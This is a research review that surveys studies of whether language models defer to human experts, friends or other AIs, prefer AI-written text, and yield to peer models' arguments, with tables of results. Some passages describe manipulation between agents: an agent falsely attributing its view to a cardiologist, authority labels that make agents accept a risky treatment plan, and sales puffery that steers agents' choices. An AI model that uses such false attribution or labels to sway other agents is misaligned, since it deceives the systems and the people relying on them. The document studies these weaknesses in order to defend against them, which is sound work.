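Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, put yes-or-no questions to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. They took 300 questions each from BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgment). The models answered each question both without any added text and with a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". Other versions replaced the experts with friends or other language models, and the number of sources ranged from one to nine. The sources gave no reasons, and the researchers chose the sources' answer at random, so it was right about half the time under every label.

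The table shows harmful conformity with nine sources, which is how often the models gave the sources' answer when that answer was wrong.

| Question set | Models' error rate alone | Nine other models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

The models would have given some of these wrong answers anyway, because they also made mistakes when answering alone. On BoolQ, nine other models added roughly 5 percentage points to the error rate, and nine experts added roughly 25. The effects of nine friends and nine other models differed by at most 2 points on any question set, so being human can't by itself explain the experts' influence.

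Counting only changed answers may hide a small preference for AI sources over friends. For Llama on BoolQ, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how much nine mistaken sources raised the odds of the wrong answer. The average shifts in log-odds were 2.31 for friends, 3.70 for other models and 7.97 for experts, which multiply the odds by about 10, 40 and 2,900. If the model alone gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.1%, these shifts would raise it to about 1%, 4% and 74%. Only the experts would change the answer, although the other models would raise the probability more than the friends.

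In a second experiment, a person and another model gave opposite yes-or-no answers. When the person was an expert and the tested model changed its original answer, it moved to the expert's side in 91% of cases on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. When the person was a friend, it moved to the friend's side in only 40%, 38% and 28% of cases, so it usually sided with the other model.

Those percentages cover few answers, because the models changed only 7–13% of their answers when an expert was involved and 4–10% when a friend was. Each question came up twice, with the two sources swapping answers, so each source opposed the model's original answer once and supported it once. That makes it possible to calculate how often each source overturned an answer.

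| Question set | Expert, against another model | Another model, against an expert | Friend, against another model | Another model, against a friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 13.0% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| StrategyQA | 13.4% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| ETHICS | 20.6% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 13.8% |

On the two factual sets, messages labelled as coming from another model had a lead of less than 2 points over those labelled as coming from a friend. The lead was larger on moral questions, which is surprising if one expects models to treat humans as better judges of ethics. The preference for experts was large on all three sets.

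### The model's own view, the user's and another AI's

In the second of three studies in *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models judge 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then showed each model a position it had not preferred, described as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting the position if that position became more probable than the model's original answer.

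| Model | Own earlier answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |

The user's answer led the other AI's by 12 to 39 points in the top three models and by at most 7 points in the rest. In Qwen-3.7-Max the other AI's answer led by 1 point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wang and Koch describe the top three as older models and the rest as newer. That grouping is approximate, since Phi-4, one of the "newer" models, came out before DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the "older" ones. Age probably isn't the whole explanation, but the gap did shrink from older to newer models within the GPT and Qwen families.

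Developers train assistants to help the user, so even the wide gaps could reflect sycophancy towards the user rather than a preference for people in general. The same assistants might give a stranger's opinion no more weight than another AI's.

On 20 of the dilemmas, Wang and Koch also tested an answer with no label, telling four models only that "an earlier response" had chosen the planted position. GPT-4o adopted this anonymous answer 11% of the time, compared with 13% when it came from another AI and 29% when it came from the user. Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the anonymous answer and the other AI's answer each 10% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini adopted the anonymous answer 23% of the time and the other AI's only 8%, so the AI label seems to have reduced the answer's influence on that model. These samples are small, with only 31 trials for each of GPT-4o's labelled answers.

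Further tests of the wording showed that the strong effect of the model's own earlier answer came mainly from the word "your". An agent that keeps notes may therefore be more influenced by another agent's suggestion if the notes record it as "your previous answer" than if they attribute it to another AI.

For some recent models, phrasing the message as an instruction mattered far more than naming who held the view. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted position 85% of the time when told to consider it while answering, but only 12% of the time when told it was the model's own previous answer. The source label also seems to stop mattering once the model has adopted a position. GPT-4o kept the planted position about 24% of the time when the researchers then argued for its original answer, whichever of the three sources they had named.

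### Stated and revealed trust

A model's *stated trust* is how trustworthy it rates a source when asked. Its *revealed trust* is how far it relies on that source when it has to choose. An agent could tell its owner that it trusts doctors more than algorithms, but then follow an algorithm's advice over a doctor's.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found this mismatch in eight models from 2024. They measured stated trust by asking the models to rate a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

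To measure revealed trust, the researchers showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them. The expert and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half the trials, so a model with no bias would choose them equally often. The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when predicting students' performance or criminals' reoffending. On heart disease, where the preference was weakest, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and otherwise expressed no preference.

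In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The table shows the chance that a model bets on the better predictor, calculated from their regression estimates.

| Models tested | Better predictor is the expert | Better predictor is the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
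| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The newer models made far fewer mistakes, and their remaining preference for algorithms just missed statistical significance. In their trust ratings, all of them put the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse, but only GPT-5 had a significant average gap, in favour of algorithms. The newer models therefore don't fit the 2024 pattern, in which models stated more trust in people but bet on algorithms.

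The two tests measure somewhat different things. For the ratings, models saw no track record, so they could only draw on general knowledge of, say, pilots and autopilots. For the bets, they had to read a record and work out who had done better. But poor arithmetic alone can't explain the older models' preference for algorithms, because these models showed no consistent preference when both predictors were algorithms.

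The bets are also only indirect evidence about how models treat advice from other language models, because they didn't include the label "LLM agent". An "algorithm" that predicts heart disease is different from another chatbot, and when Bo and colleagues changed "algorithm" to "LLM agent" in the rating task, the 2024 models' stated trust in it fell.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, measured reliance more directly. They gave GPT-4 two forecasts of the same quantity, labelled as coming from a person, a machine-learning model or an unidentified source, and asked it for a final forecast. The closer the final forecast was to one source, the more weight that source had received:

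> weight on the person = distance from the machine's forecast / (distance from the person's + distance from the machine's)

If the person forecasts 100, the machine 200 and GPT-4 settles on 160, the person's weight is 40/(60 + 40), or 40%. The human label lowered a forecast's weight by about 1.5 percentage points compared with an unidentified source, while the machine label made no detectable difference. Neither label detectably changed how much trust GPT-4 reported. The drop is too small to matter in most decisions, but it is another effect that asking a model about its trust would have missed.

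### The same text under different labels

Other researchers keep a whole passage the same and change its supposed author. These experiments measure how models judge a text, but not whether it persuades them.

In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), 13 models and 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4. The models chose GPT-4's passage 30% of the time when it was labelled as AI-written and 64% when the researchers swapped the labels, a difference of 34 points. People chose it 48% and 62% of the time, a difference of 14 points. Without labels, the models chose each passage about half the time.

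*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite when it asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. People gave fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when the label named a human author and 2.53 when it named an AI. The ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed with the label.

One possible explanation is that models rely on a label when the text itself doesn't settle the question. A model can identify a fallacy from the text, but which passage better imitates a style is partly a matter of taste. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different models. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Label Effects* that people and model judges both trusted the same content more when it was labelled as written by a human, so the stability that Nahar and colleagues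 found doesn't extend to every kind of judgment.

Different human labels can also have different effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 assessments from four models, which judged statements on social, political and health topics. According to the University of Zurich, stating the author's nationality was enough to shift the models' judgments. An experiment that compares "a person" with "an AI" may therefore get a different result from one that compares "a French person" with "an AI".

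### "Human" or "expert"

Bajaj and Tiganj's result is hard to interpret mainly because a human expert differs from "another LLM" in being both human and an expert. The experiment's comparison with friends helps separate the two effects, because friends are human but not experts, and they had about as much influence as other models. But the experiment had no AI experts, so it can't show whether nine specialist medical AI systems would sway a model as much as nine doctors.

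Other work suggests that much of the label's effect would come from how expert the source seems. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that models usually made more favourable decisions about people described as competent and honest, such as offering them larger loans. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that labels such as "expert" or "team lead" made models more likely to choose the answer the labelled source endorsed, whether it was right or wrong.

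AI agents, like humans, can be more persuasive when they are labelled as authorities. In a medical example from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent in a chain recommended treating severe pneumonia with a single antibiotic. Two later agents rejected the plan, partly because guidelines called for a combination of drugs. When the prompt introduced the first agent as an authority, the same two agents accepted the plan, even with a warning that authorities can be wrong. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the label has this effect.

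Two experiments came close to giving the human and the AI equal credentials. Bo and colleagues reran their rating task with an "expert algorithm" named to match the human expert, such as an autonomous driving algorithm compared with a driver. The gap in stated trust narrowed, but every model still favoured the human. Haverals and Martin gave the AI better credentials, comparing the label "written by an award-winning AI" with "written by a human", and the models' preference for the human label stayed about as large. Models can therefore still prefer people when the AI has credentials, at least in trust ratings from 2024 and in judgements of literary writing.

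Neither experiment tested whether a model would abandon its answer. A better test would attach each of four labels (ordinary person, human expert, ordinary AI system and expert AI system) to the same wrong answers. It could also include a control that repeats the answer without naming anyone, as *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) does. If the expert AI label had as much influence as the human expert label, labelling the expert as human would add no influence.

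### Invented sources and short tasks

The experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment were fictional, and the researchers made their answers right only half the time. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the label, but the models had no way to know it. If nine independent experts are each right 80% of the time, their unanimous answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 4^9, or about 262,000, so even a model that was 99% sure of a different answer should switch. By that standard, the models that held out against nine experts gave them too little weight, unless they suspected a trick or could see the right answer in the passage.

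The same reasoning could justify giving nine language models less weight. Models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, so agreement among nine of them may be little stronger evidence than one model's answer. Some of the gap between experts and models could therefore reflect sound judgment rather than prejudice.

Real experts also give reasons, which might matter more than their titles. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested titles alongside arguments by adding a note that gave the source of a persuasive message a supervisory role. In four of six models, the note reduced resistance to false claims on all three question sets, by 6 percentage points on average. It made almost no difference to a small Llama model, which accepted the false claims nearly every time anyway, and it made Mistral 7B 17 to 30 points more resistant. A title can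 therefore have an effect even when the message contains an argument, but the direction varies by model.

Most of these tasks also end after one answer, whereas an agent at work may deal with the same partner many times and learn how reliable it is. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested this learning in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios, compared with 57–82% for the other six models. Some of them responded to the evidence but overreacted. For example, after a partner succeeded, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 still paid for a more protective contract than they needed.

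Chu and Huang's scenarios state the rules and costs, which real work rarely does, and they don't compare human partners with AI ones. But the 2026 bets in Bo and colleagues' experiment do test a label against a track record, and the newer models nearly always chose the algorithm over the human expert when the algorithm had done better. The "expert" label probably has the most influence when a model has no other information to judge by.

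### An agent that claims to relay an expert's view

None of the experiments above directly tests what happens when an AI system passes on a view it attributes to a human expert. For example, an agent checking a prescription might receive this message from another agent: "I asked a cardiologist, and she says this dose is safe."

The models in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment saw only a prompt whose writer claimed to have asked experts, so the large effect of experts is already an effect of second-hand reports. It is still unknown whether such a report would have less influence if it came from another agent instead of the user.

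It should lose some if the other agent is less reliable. Say the checking agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the dose is dangerous, and that cardiologists are right about such questions 90% of the time. If the report is genuine, the chance that the dose is safe rises to

> (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

Now suppose that the other agent really consults a cardiologist only half the time and otherwise invents a verdict at random. It would then report "safe" for 70% of safe doses (half of 90% plus half of 50%) and 30% of dangerous ones. The chance that the dose is safe becomes

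> (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%

The checking agent should accept the dose in the first case and keep its objection in the second, even though the message is the same. A model that responds mainly to the word "cardiologist" would accept it both times.

A preference for human experts may be a weakness against other AI systems, because an agent whose own opinion carries little weight could gain influence simply by falsely attributing that opinion to an expert. Software could prevent this by recording who was consulted and showing that record to the receiving agent, which would then not have to rely on the sender's label.

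## Whether AI systems prefer text written by AI

When models choose between two descriptions of the same thing without being told who wrote them, they usually pick the one an AI system wrote. For descriptions of consumer products, they do so far more often than people do. There is much less evidence that AI-written text is better than human-written text at changing a model's answer.

### The "AI–AI bias" experiments

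In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) started with 109 product descriptions from a shopping website, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 plot summaries of films, all written by people. Five models then wrote their own versions. For the products, the models worked from a bare list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from each human description, so they had the facts without the human wording. For the papers, they read everything except the abstract and had to roughly match the abstract's length. For the films, they had only the title and year, so they had to recall the plot.

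The same five models then chose between the human version and an AI version of each item. The instructions asked about the item and not the prose: which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, which film to buy. Each pair came up twice, in opposite orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Reversing the order stops that habit from favouring either author, but the habit still hides part of any preference. If order alone decides 40% of a model's choices and the model picks the AI version in 90% of the rest, its total is only

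> 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74%

Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice, with six judging each type of text, without knowing who had written each version. The only AI-written versions they saw were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Text | AI writer | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
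| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

This design has both human and AI authors and both human and AI audiences, which the environmental messaging experiment did not. The human audience serves as a check on quality, because if GPT-4 simply wrote better, people should choose its versions too. They did with abstracts, but with products they mostly chose the human version, while the models chose GPT-4's almost nine times in ten.

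Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that six people per type of text is a very small sample. The gap for GPT-4's product descriptions is probably too large to be explained by a few unusual participants, but the gaps for abstracts and films might disappear in a larger study. People could also answer "no preference", while the models had to choose. If those answers counted against the AI version, the human percentages are somewhat too low.

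### Prejudice or style

Laurito and colleagues modelled their experiments on studies of job discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), Zekai Yu objected that the models were not told who wrote each text, so they may have responded to stylistic features that AI text happens to have. The human texts may also have been less polished, and a model trained to recognise effective communication may favour more polished text for good reason.

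Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that professionals often write product descriptions and academics put a lot of work into abstracts. They also pointed out that they define the bias as the amount by which models' preference for AI text exceeds people's, so writing that is effective with everyone doesn't count towards it. They accepted that style could cause the bias through a "halo effect", in which a model favours a product because its description is in AI-style prose, although the prose is no evidence about the product.

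Yu is right that the experiments can't show that models recognise an AI author, but a seller whose product loses out because of its description is harmed just as much if the cause is style. A bigger problem is that bias is defined as the gap between models' and people's preferences. Both descriptions are of the same product, so a chooser who ignored style would pick each about half the time. With GPT-4's descriptions, models chose the AI version 39 percentage points more often than that, and people 14 points less often. With GPT-3.5's, models chose it 16 points more often and people 21 points less often, so more than half of the gap came from people's preference for human writing. The evidence that models favour AI product descriptions is therefore strongest for GPT-4's.

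### One taste or five

A model might prefer AI text in general or only its own. The difference matters in hiring, where an applicant may use one model to write a résumé and the employer may use another to screen it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines this situation. If every model favoured its own prose, applicants would gain from guessing which one the employer uses, but if models have similar preferences, the same résumé should do well with all of them.

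In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used the public data from the AI–AI bias experiments to measure how much more often a model chose its own text. The analysis allowed for the fact that some models write descriptions that appeal to every chooser, and that some choosers pick AI text more often whichever model wrote it.

| Text | Extra preference for own text, in points | 95% confidence interval |
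|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Film summaries | 5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | 1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

None of these differs significantly from zero. If there were an extra preference of 5 points, the combined data would have revealed it 97% of the time, so a large preference is unlikely. But the data can't rule out a preference of 2 or 3 points. The film result is the least reliable, partly because GPT-3.5 often failed to make a valid choice. In three runs of the same comparison, it chose GPT-4's summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time.

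The shared preference is much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, discloses a business interest in the answer, but anyone can recompute the figures from the public data.

The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and other research doesn't rule out self-preference elsewhere. Żatuchin's literature review includes a test of 20 model judges on pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other. Several studies found that judges favour models from the same family by about 3 to 12 points. Some apparent self-preference is justified, because on checkable questions strong models often prefer their own answers when those answers are right.

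### What models might be responding to

Models don't score a text highly just because an AI wrote it. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked models to score debate speeches from 1 to 5. Qwen-72B, one of the better judges, gave speeches by human experts about 4 on average and speeches by GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 1.5. People scored the GPT-2 speeches almost two points higher than Qwen-72B did. But five strong judges scored speeches by GPT-4.1 above the experts' speeches. These judges included Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3, so a preference for their own writing can't explain the result.

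Quality is the obvious explanation for the change between GPT-2 and GPT-4.1, but nobody collected human scores for the GPT-4.1 speeches. The comparison may also have been unfair to the experts, whose speeches were transcripts of spoken recordings. People sometimes favor AI-written text too. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowd workers compared AI-written arguments with human comments that had changed somebody's opinion, and in 83% of cases they judged the AI's argument more likely to change the person's view. However, quality can't easily explain the product results, because people preferred the human descriptions.

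More specifically, an apparent preference for AI authors could be a preference for sales language, which a person can write as easily as a model can. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how AI agents choose between software tools by reading short descriptions. Adding several phrases of uncheckable praise, such as "world-class", raised the share of agents choosing a tool by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as adding a checkable specification did.

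*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the AI–AI bias study, partly tests whether the preference arises because the writing model was trying to sell the product. In one version, the researchers told the model to make the product attractive to buyers. In another, they left out that instruction and the product's original title. Averaged over eight choosers, the preference for GPT-4's descriptions was 83% in both versions, while the preference for GPT-3.5's fell from about 67% to 61%. The instruction therefore explains little of the preference for GPT-4's text, although GPT-4 may praise products without being told to.

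Predictable wording may also explain the preference. Models write by choosing probable words, so their text tends to be easy for other models to predict. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*, which is lower when a model can predict the text more easily. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the average perplexity of passages written by people fell from 36 to 25 when GPT-3.5 paraphrased them and to 19 when Llama 2 did. Żatuchin's review cites a study in which model judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it, which would lead different models to favor the same texts. It also cites a study in which rewriting two answers in the same style cut judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half, so style seems to account for a good part of that preference.

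The evidence that models favour surface-level formatting more than people do is weaker. Chen, Chen and Li conclude this from their Reddit replies, but the associations they estimated for the two groups were almost equal. The effect of style also varies with the type of question. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that false text in a formal style misled models more on questions that required matching a fact, while a narrative, subjective style misled them more on those that required several steps of reasoning.

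### Search systems and their training

An agent that searches the web reads only what the search system ranks near the top. Many systems use a *dense retriever*, a model that converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's. Earlier researchers reported that dense retrievers rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They suggested that the reason was low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the text.

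Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the ranking result but traced it to training. All four retrievers in their replication had been trained on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search questions and passages, so they tested retrievers before and after different kinds of training. The retrievers searched a mixture of human passages and Llama 2 rewrites of them. The table shows how often one retriever, Contriever, ranked the human version of the correct passage first and how often it ranked the Llama 2 version first, for questions that people had typed into Google.

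| Contriever's training | Human passage first | AI passage first |
|---|---|---|
| General training only | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Then MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Then human passages of the tested kind | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Then AI-rewritten versions of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The same retriever can favour human or AI text, depending on its training data. In this part of the study, which tested four retrievers on two sets of passages, the retrievers favoured AI text in four of the eight cases before training on MS MARCO and in seven afterwards. The effect was less uniform than Xion and Nejdl suggest, since in three of the eight cases this training weakened an existing preference for AI text. It is also unclear why training on MS MARCO would lead retrievers to favour AI text, given that people wrote its passages.

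Perplexity did not explain the rankings. If it had, the retrievers would usually have given the higher rank to the version that was more predictable to them. They did so close to 50% of the time, as expected by chance, and Contriever did so only 42% of the time on scientific passages. This is good evidence against the perplexity explanation for retrievers, but weaker evidence about chat models, which read and judge text differently.

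### Answering from two conflicting passages

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), Tan, Sun and colleagues gave models a question with two passages of similar length, one from Wikipedia and one written by an AI system. The passages led to different answers, only one of which was right. On one set of questions, GPT-4 answered correctly 91% of the time when the AI passage had the right answer, but only 18% of the time when the Wikipedia passage did, although it had answered all of the latter questions correctly with the Wikipedia passage alone. The models also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

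Two differences between the passages explain part of the models' preference for the AI ones. The AI passages shared more words with the question, and the preference was stronger where that difference was larger. The Wikipedia passages were also fragments, because search software cuts articles into pieces of fixed length. When the researchers cut longer AI passages to a similar length, the share of answers that followed the AI passage fell from about 88% to 74% for GPT-3.5 and from 80% to 61% for a version of Llama 2. These figures count only answers that followed one of the two passages.

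Chen, Jin and colleagues removed most of these differences by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 paraphrase human passages instead of writing new ones. They then replaced the correct answer in one passage with a false answer. The table shows how often each model's answer came from the true passage.

| Model and question set | Human passage true, own passage false | Own passage true, human passage false |
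|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2, MS MARCO | 67.3% | 68.0% |

The columns never differ by more than 0.7 points, whereas the right-hand column should be clearly higher if models relied more on their own prose. Self-preference appeared in two other conditions. When both passages were false, GPT-3.5 relied on its own over the human one 64% of the time on Natural Questions. When a model wrote a passage from the question and its answer, GPT-3.5 chose that passage 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, although Llama 2 showed no consistent preference.

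That last condition is close to what Tan and colleagues tested, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. An AI-written passage seems to have an advantage when it addresses the question directly. A person could write such a passage too, but an AI system can produce one for every question at almost no cost.

### Preferring a text and being persuaded by it

A model can prefer a text without being persuaded by it. Suppose a model reads two essays in favour of nuclear power and picks the AI-written one as better. If it rated nuclear power at 50 out of 100 before reading them and still does, neither essay has persuaded it. Chen, Jin and colleagues found a similar difference between how GPT-3.5 rated passages and which ones it used. When asked to rate passages from 1 to 5, it gave its own false passages an average of 4.09 and true human passages an average of 4.00. But when it had to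 answer a question from a pair containing one of each, it used the true human passage 70% of the time.

Choosing a product is closer to persuasion than rating an essay is, because the description affects what the model recommends. But a forced choice doesn't show how strongly a model prefers an option. A model that would score one product 7.1 and the other 7.0 could pick the first every time, just as a model that scored them 9 and 2 would. The 89% for GPT-4's product descriptions could come from a slight preference that would disappear if the human-described product were a little cheaper. The experiments didn't test this, because both descriptions in each pair were of the same product.

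There seems to be no adequate experiment that sets human-written arguments against AI-written ones to see which changes a model's stance. The study by Tan and colleagues comes closest, but it tested models that are now several generations old on factual questions, and its passages differed in more than authorship. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tests both how credible models find misinformation and what they do in response, using AI-generated stories and false claims from fact-checking archives, but these are not two versions of the same claims.

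A suitable experiment would collect arguments for the same positions from skilled people and from AI systems, match them for length and factual claims, and measure a model's stance before and after it read one or both. It would also need to test the arguments on people, to show whether any advantage of the AI-written arguments was specific to models.

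## What makes one model yield to another

When two models disagree, the outcome depends more on which model reads the argument than on which model wrote it, according to two large experiments from 2026. The evidence is less consistent on why some models yield so easily and whether larger models are harder to persuade. None of these experiments used human persuaders, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether models are more persuadable by AI systems than by humans.

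### Two models and two rounds

Laustsen and colleagues gave pairs of open models short texts to classify. The models decided whether a statement was positive or negative, whether the answer to a common-sense question was yes or no, or whether a remark was sarcastic or literal. The seven models were Gemma 4B and 27B, Llama 8B and 70B, Qwen 7B and 72B, and GPT-OSS 20B. The numbers give each model's size in billions of weights.

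In the first round, both models labelled the same text independently and explained their choice, ten times each. In the second round, one of them read its own earlier answer alongside an opposing answer and explanation from the other, then chose again. Ten repetitions of this round showed how far the probability of each label had moved. Where both models had given each label at least once, the researchers could test influence in both directions and add the results:

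> influence score = rise in the chance of "sarcastic" when the peer argues for it + rise in the chance of "literal" when the peer argues for it

Suppose a model labels a remark sarcastic in 8 of 10 runs and literal in 2. After reading a peer's argument for "literal", it answers "literal" in 7 of 10 runs, a rise of 0.5. After reading an argument for "sarcastic", it answers "sarcastic" every time, a rise of 0.2. The influence score is the sum of the two rises, 0.7. The highest possible score is 1, because the rises can be at most 0.8 and 0.2. The published score also corrects for random variation in the answers and for each model's bias towards one label. A separate backfiring score measures movement away from the peer's answer.

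Most influence scores were above 0.5, and many were above 0.75. The table shows how far four of the models moved when the peer was a copy of the same model, and how far they moved on average when the peer was one of the other three.

| Audience | Sarcasm: copy / others | Common sense: copy / others | Sentiment: copy / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
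| Llama 70B | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.57 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.65 |

GPT-OSS yielded more to its own copies than to other models, while Llama did the opposite. This may have little to do with which model the peer was, because the two figures in each cell come from different mixtures of texts. Two copies of a model can disagree only about texts that the model labels inconsistently, whereas two different models also disagree about texts that each labels consistently.

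The main experiment had no control group in which the model reconsidered its answer without a peer. However, the model's answers hardly changed when the peer agreed with it in the sarcasm task, so being asked twice probably explains little. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) provides further evidence that peers influence a model's answers. Models that abandoned a right answer under pressure from unanimous peers mostly switched to the answer the peers had named. If the models had merely become unsure, their new answers should have been spread over the other options.

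### Audience and persuader

Laustsen and colleagues averaged each model's scores separately as an audience and as a persuader. The averages varied much more between audiences (a standard deviation of 0.19) than between persuaders (0.10). Gemma 27B was the easiest model to persuade in all three tasks, with averages from 0.78 to 0.89. It was also one of the more effective persuaders, so a persuasive model isn't always hard to persuade.

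In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance with a different method. They told seven models to write arguments for wrong answers to 2,052 multiple-choice questions. In a fresh conversation, a model answered a question and, if it was right, read one of these arguments. The prompt presented the argument only as reasoning that supported another choice, without insisting or expressing disagreement. The models still abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. When the researchers swapped arguments between models, the model reading the argument accounted for 76.7% of the variation in how often answers flipped, and the model that wrote it accounted for 12.0%.

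These shares depend on which models took part. All the persuaders were language models following the same instruction, so their arguments may have been similar, while the audiences ranged from very stable to almost incapable of holding an answer. Adding unusually good or bad persuaders, human or AI, would raise the persuader's share. Still, to find out whether an agent will be talked out of a correct answer, it is probably best to test that agent before considering its likely opponents.

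The experiment also compared each model's own arguments with those of the other six. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each audience abandoned after reading ten-sentence arguments.

| Audience | Its own argument | Other models' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 45.8% | 48.8% |
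| GPT-5.1 | 21.3% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 15.7% | 13.6% |

On average, models' own arguments were only 1.6 points more effective against them than other models' arguments, so there is no sign that models are generally more vulnerable to their own reasoning. Some of the differences probably reflect the quality of the arguments. GPT-5.1, Gemma and the largest Qwen model wrote the most effective arguments against other models, and all three were slightly more vulnerable to their own. Llama 8B wrote the least effective arguments and was more vulnerable to other models' arguments than to its own.

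However, part of the stable models' lead as persuaders comes from having easier audiences. Their arguments flipped other models at least 57% of the time, compared with 24% for Llama 8B's. No model argued against itself in this comparison, so Llama 8B was the only one that never faced the most easily persuaded model. If all seven had argued equally well, the differences in audience alone would have put GPT-5.1 at about 54% and Llama 8B at about 40%.

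### Certainty and backfire

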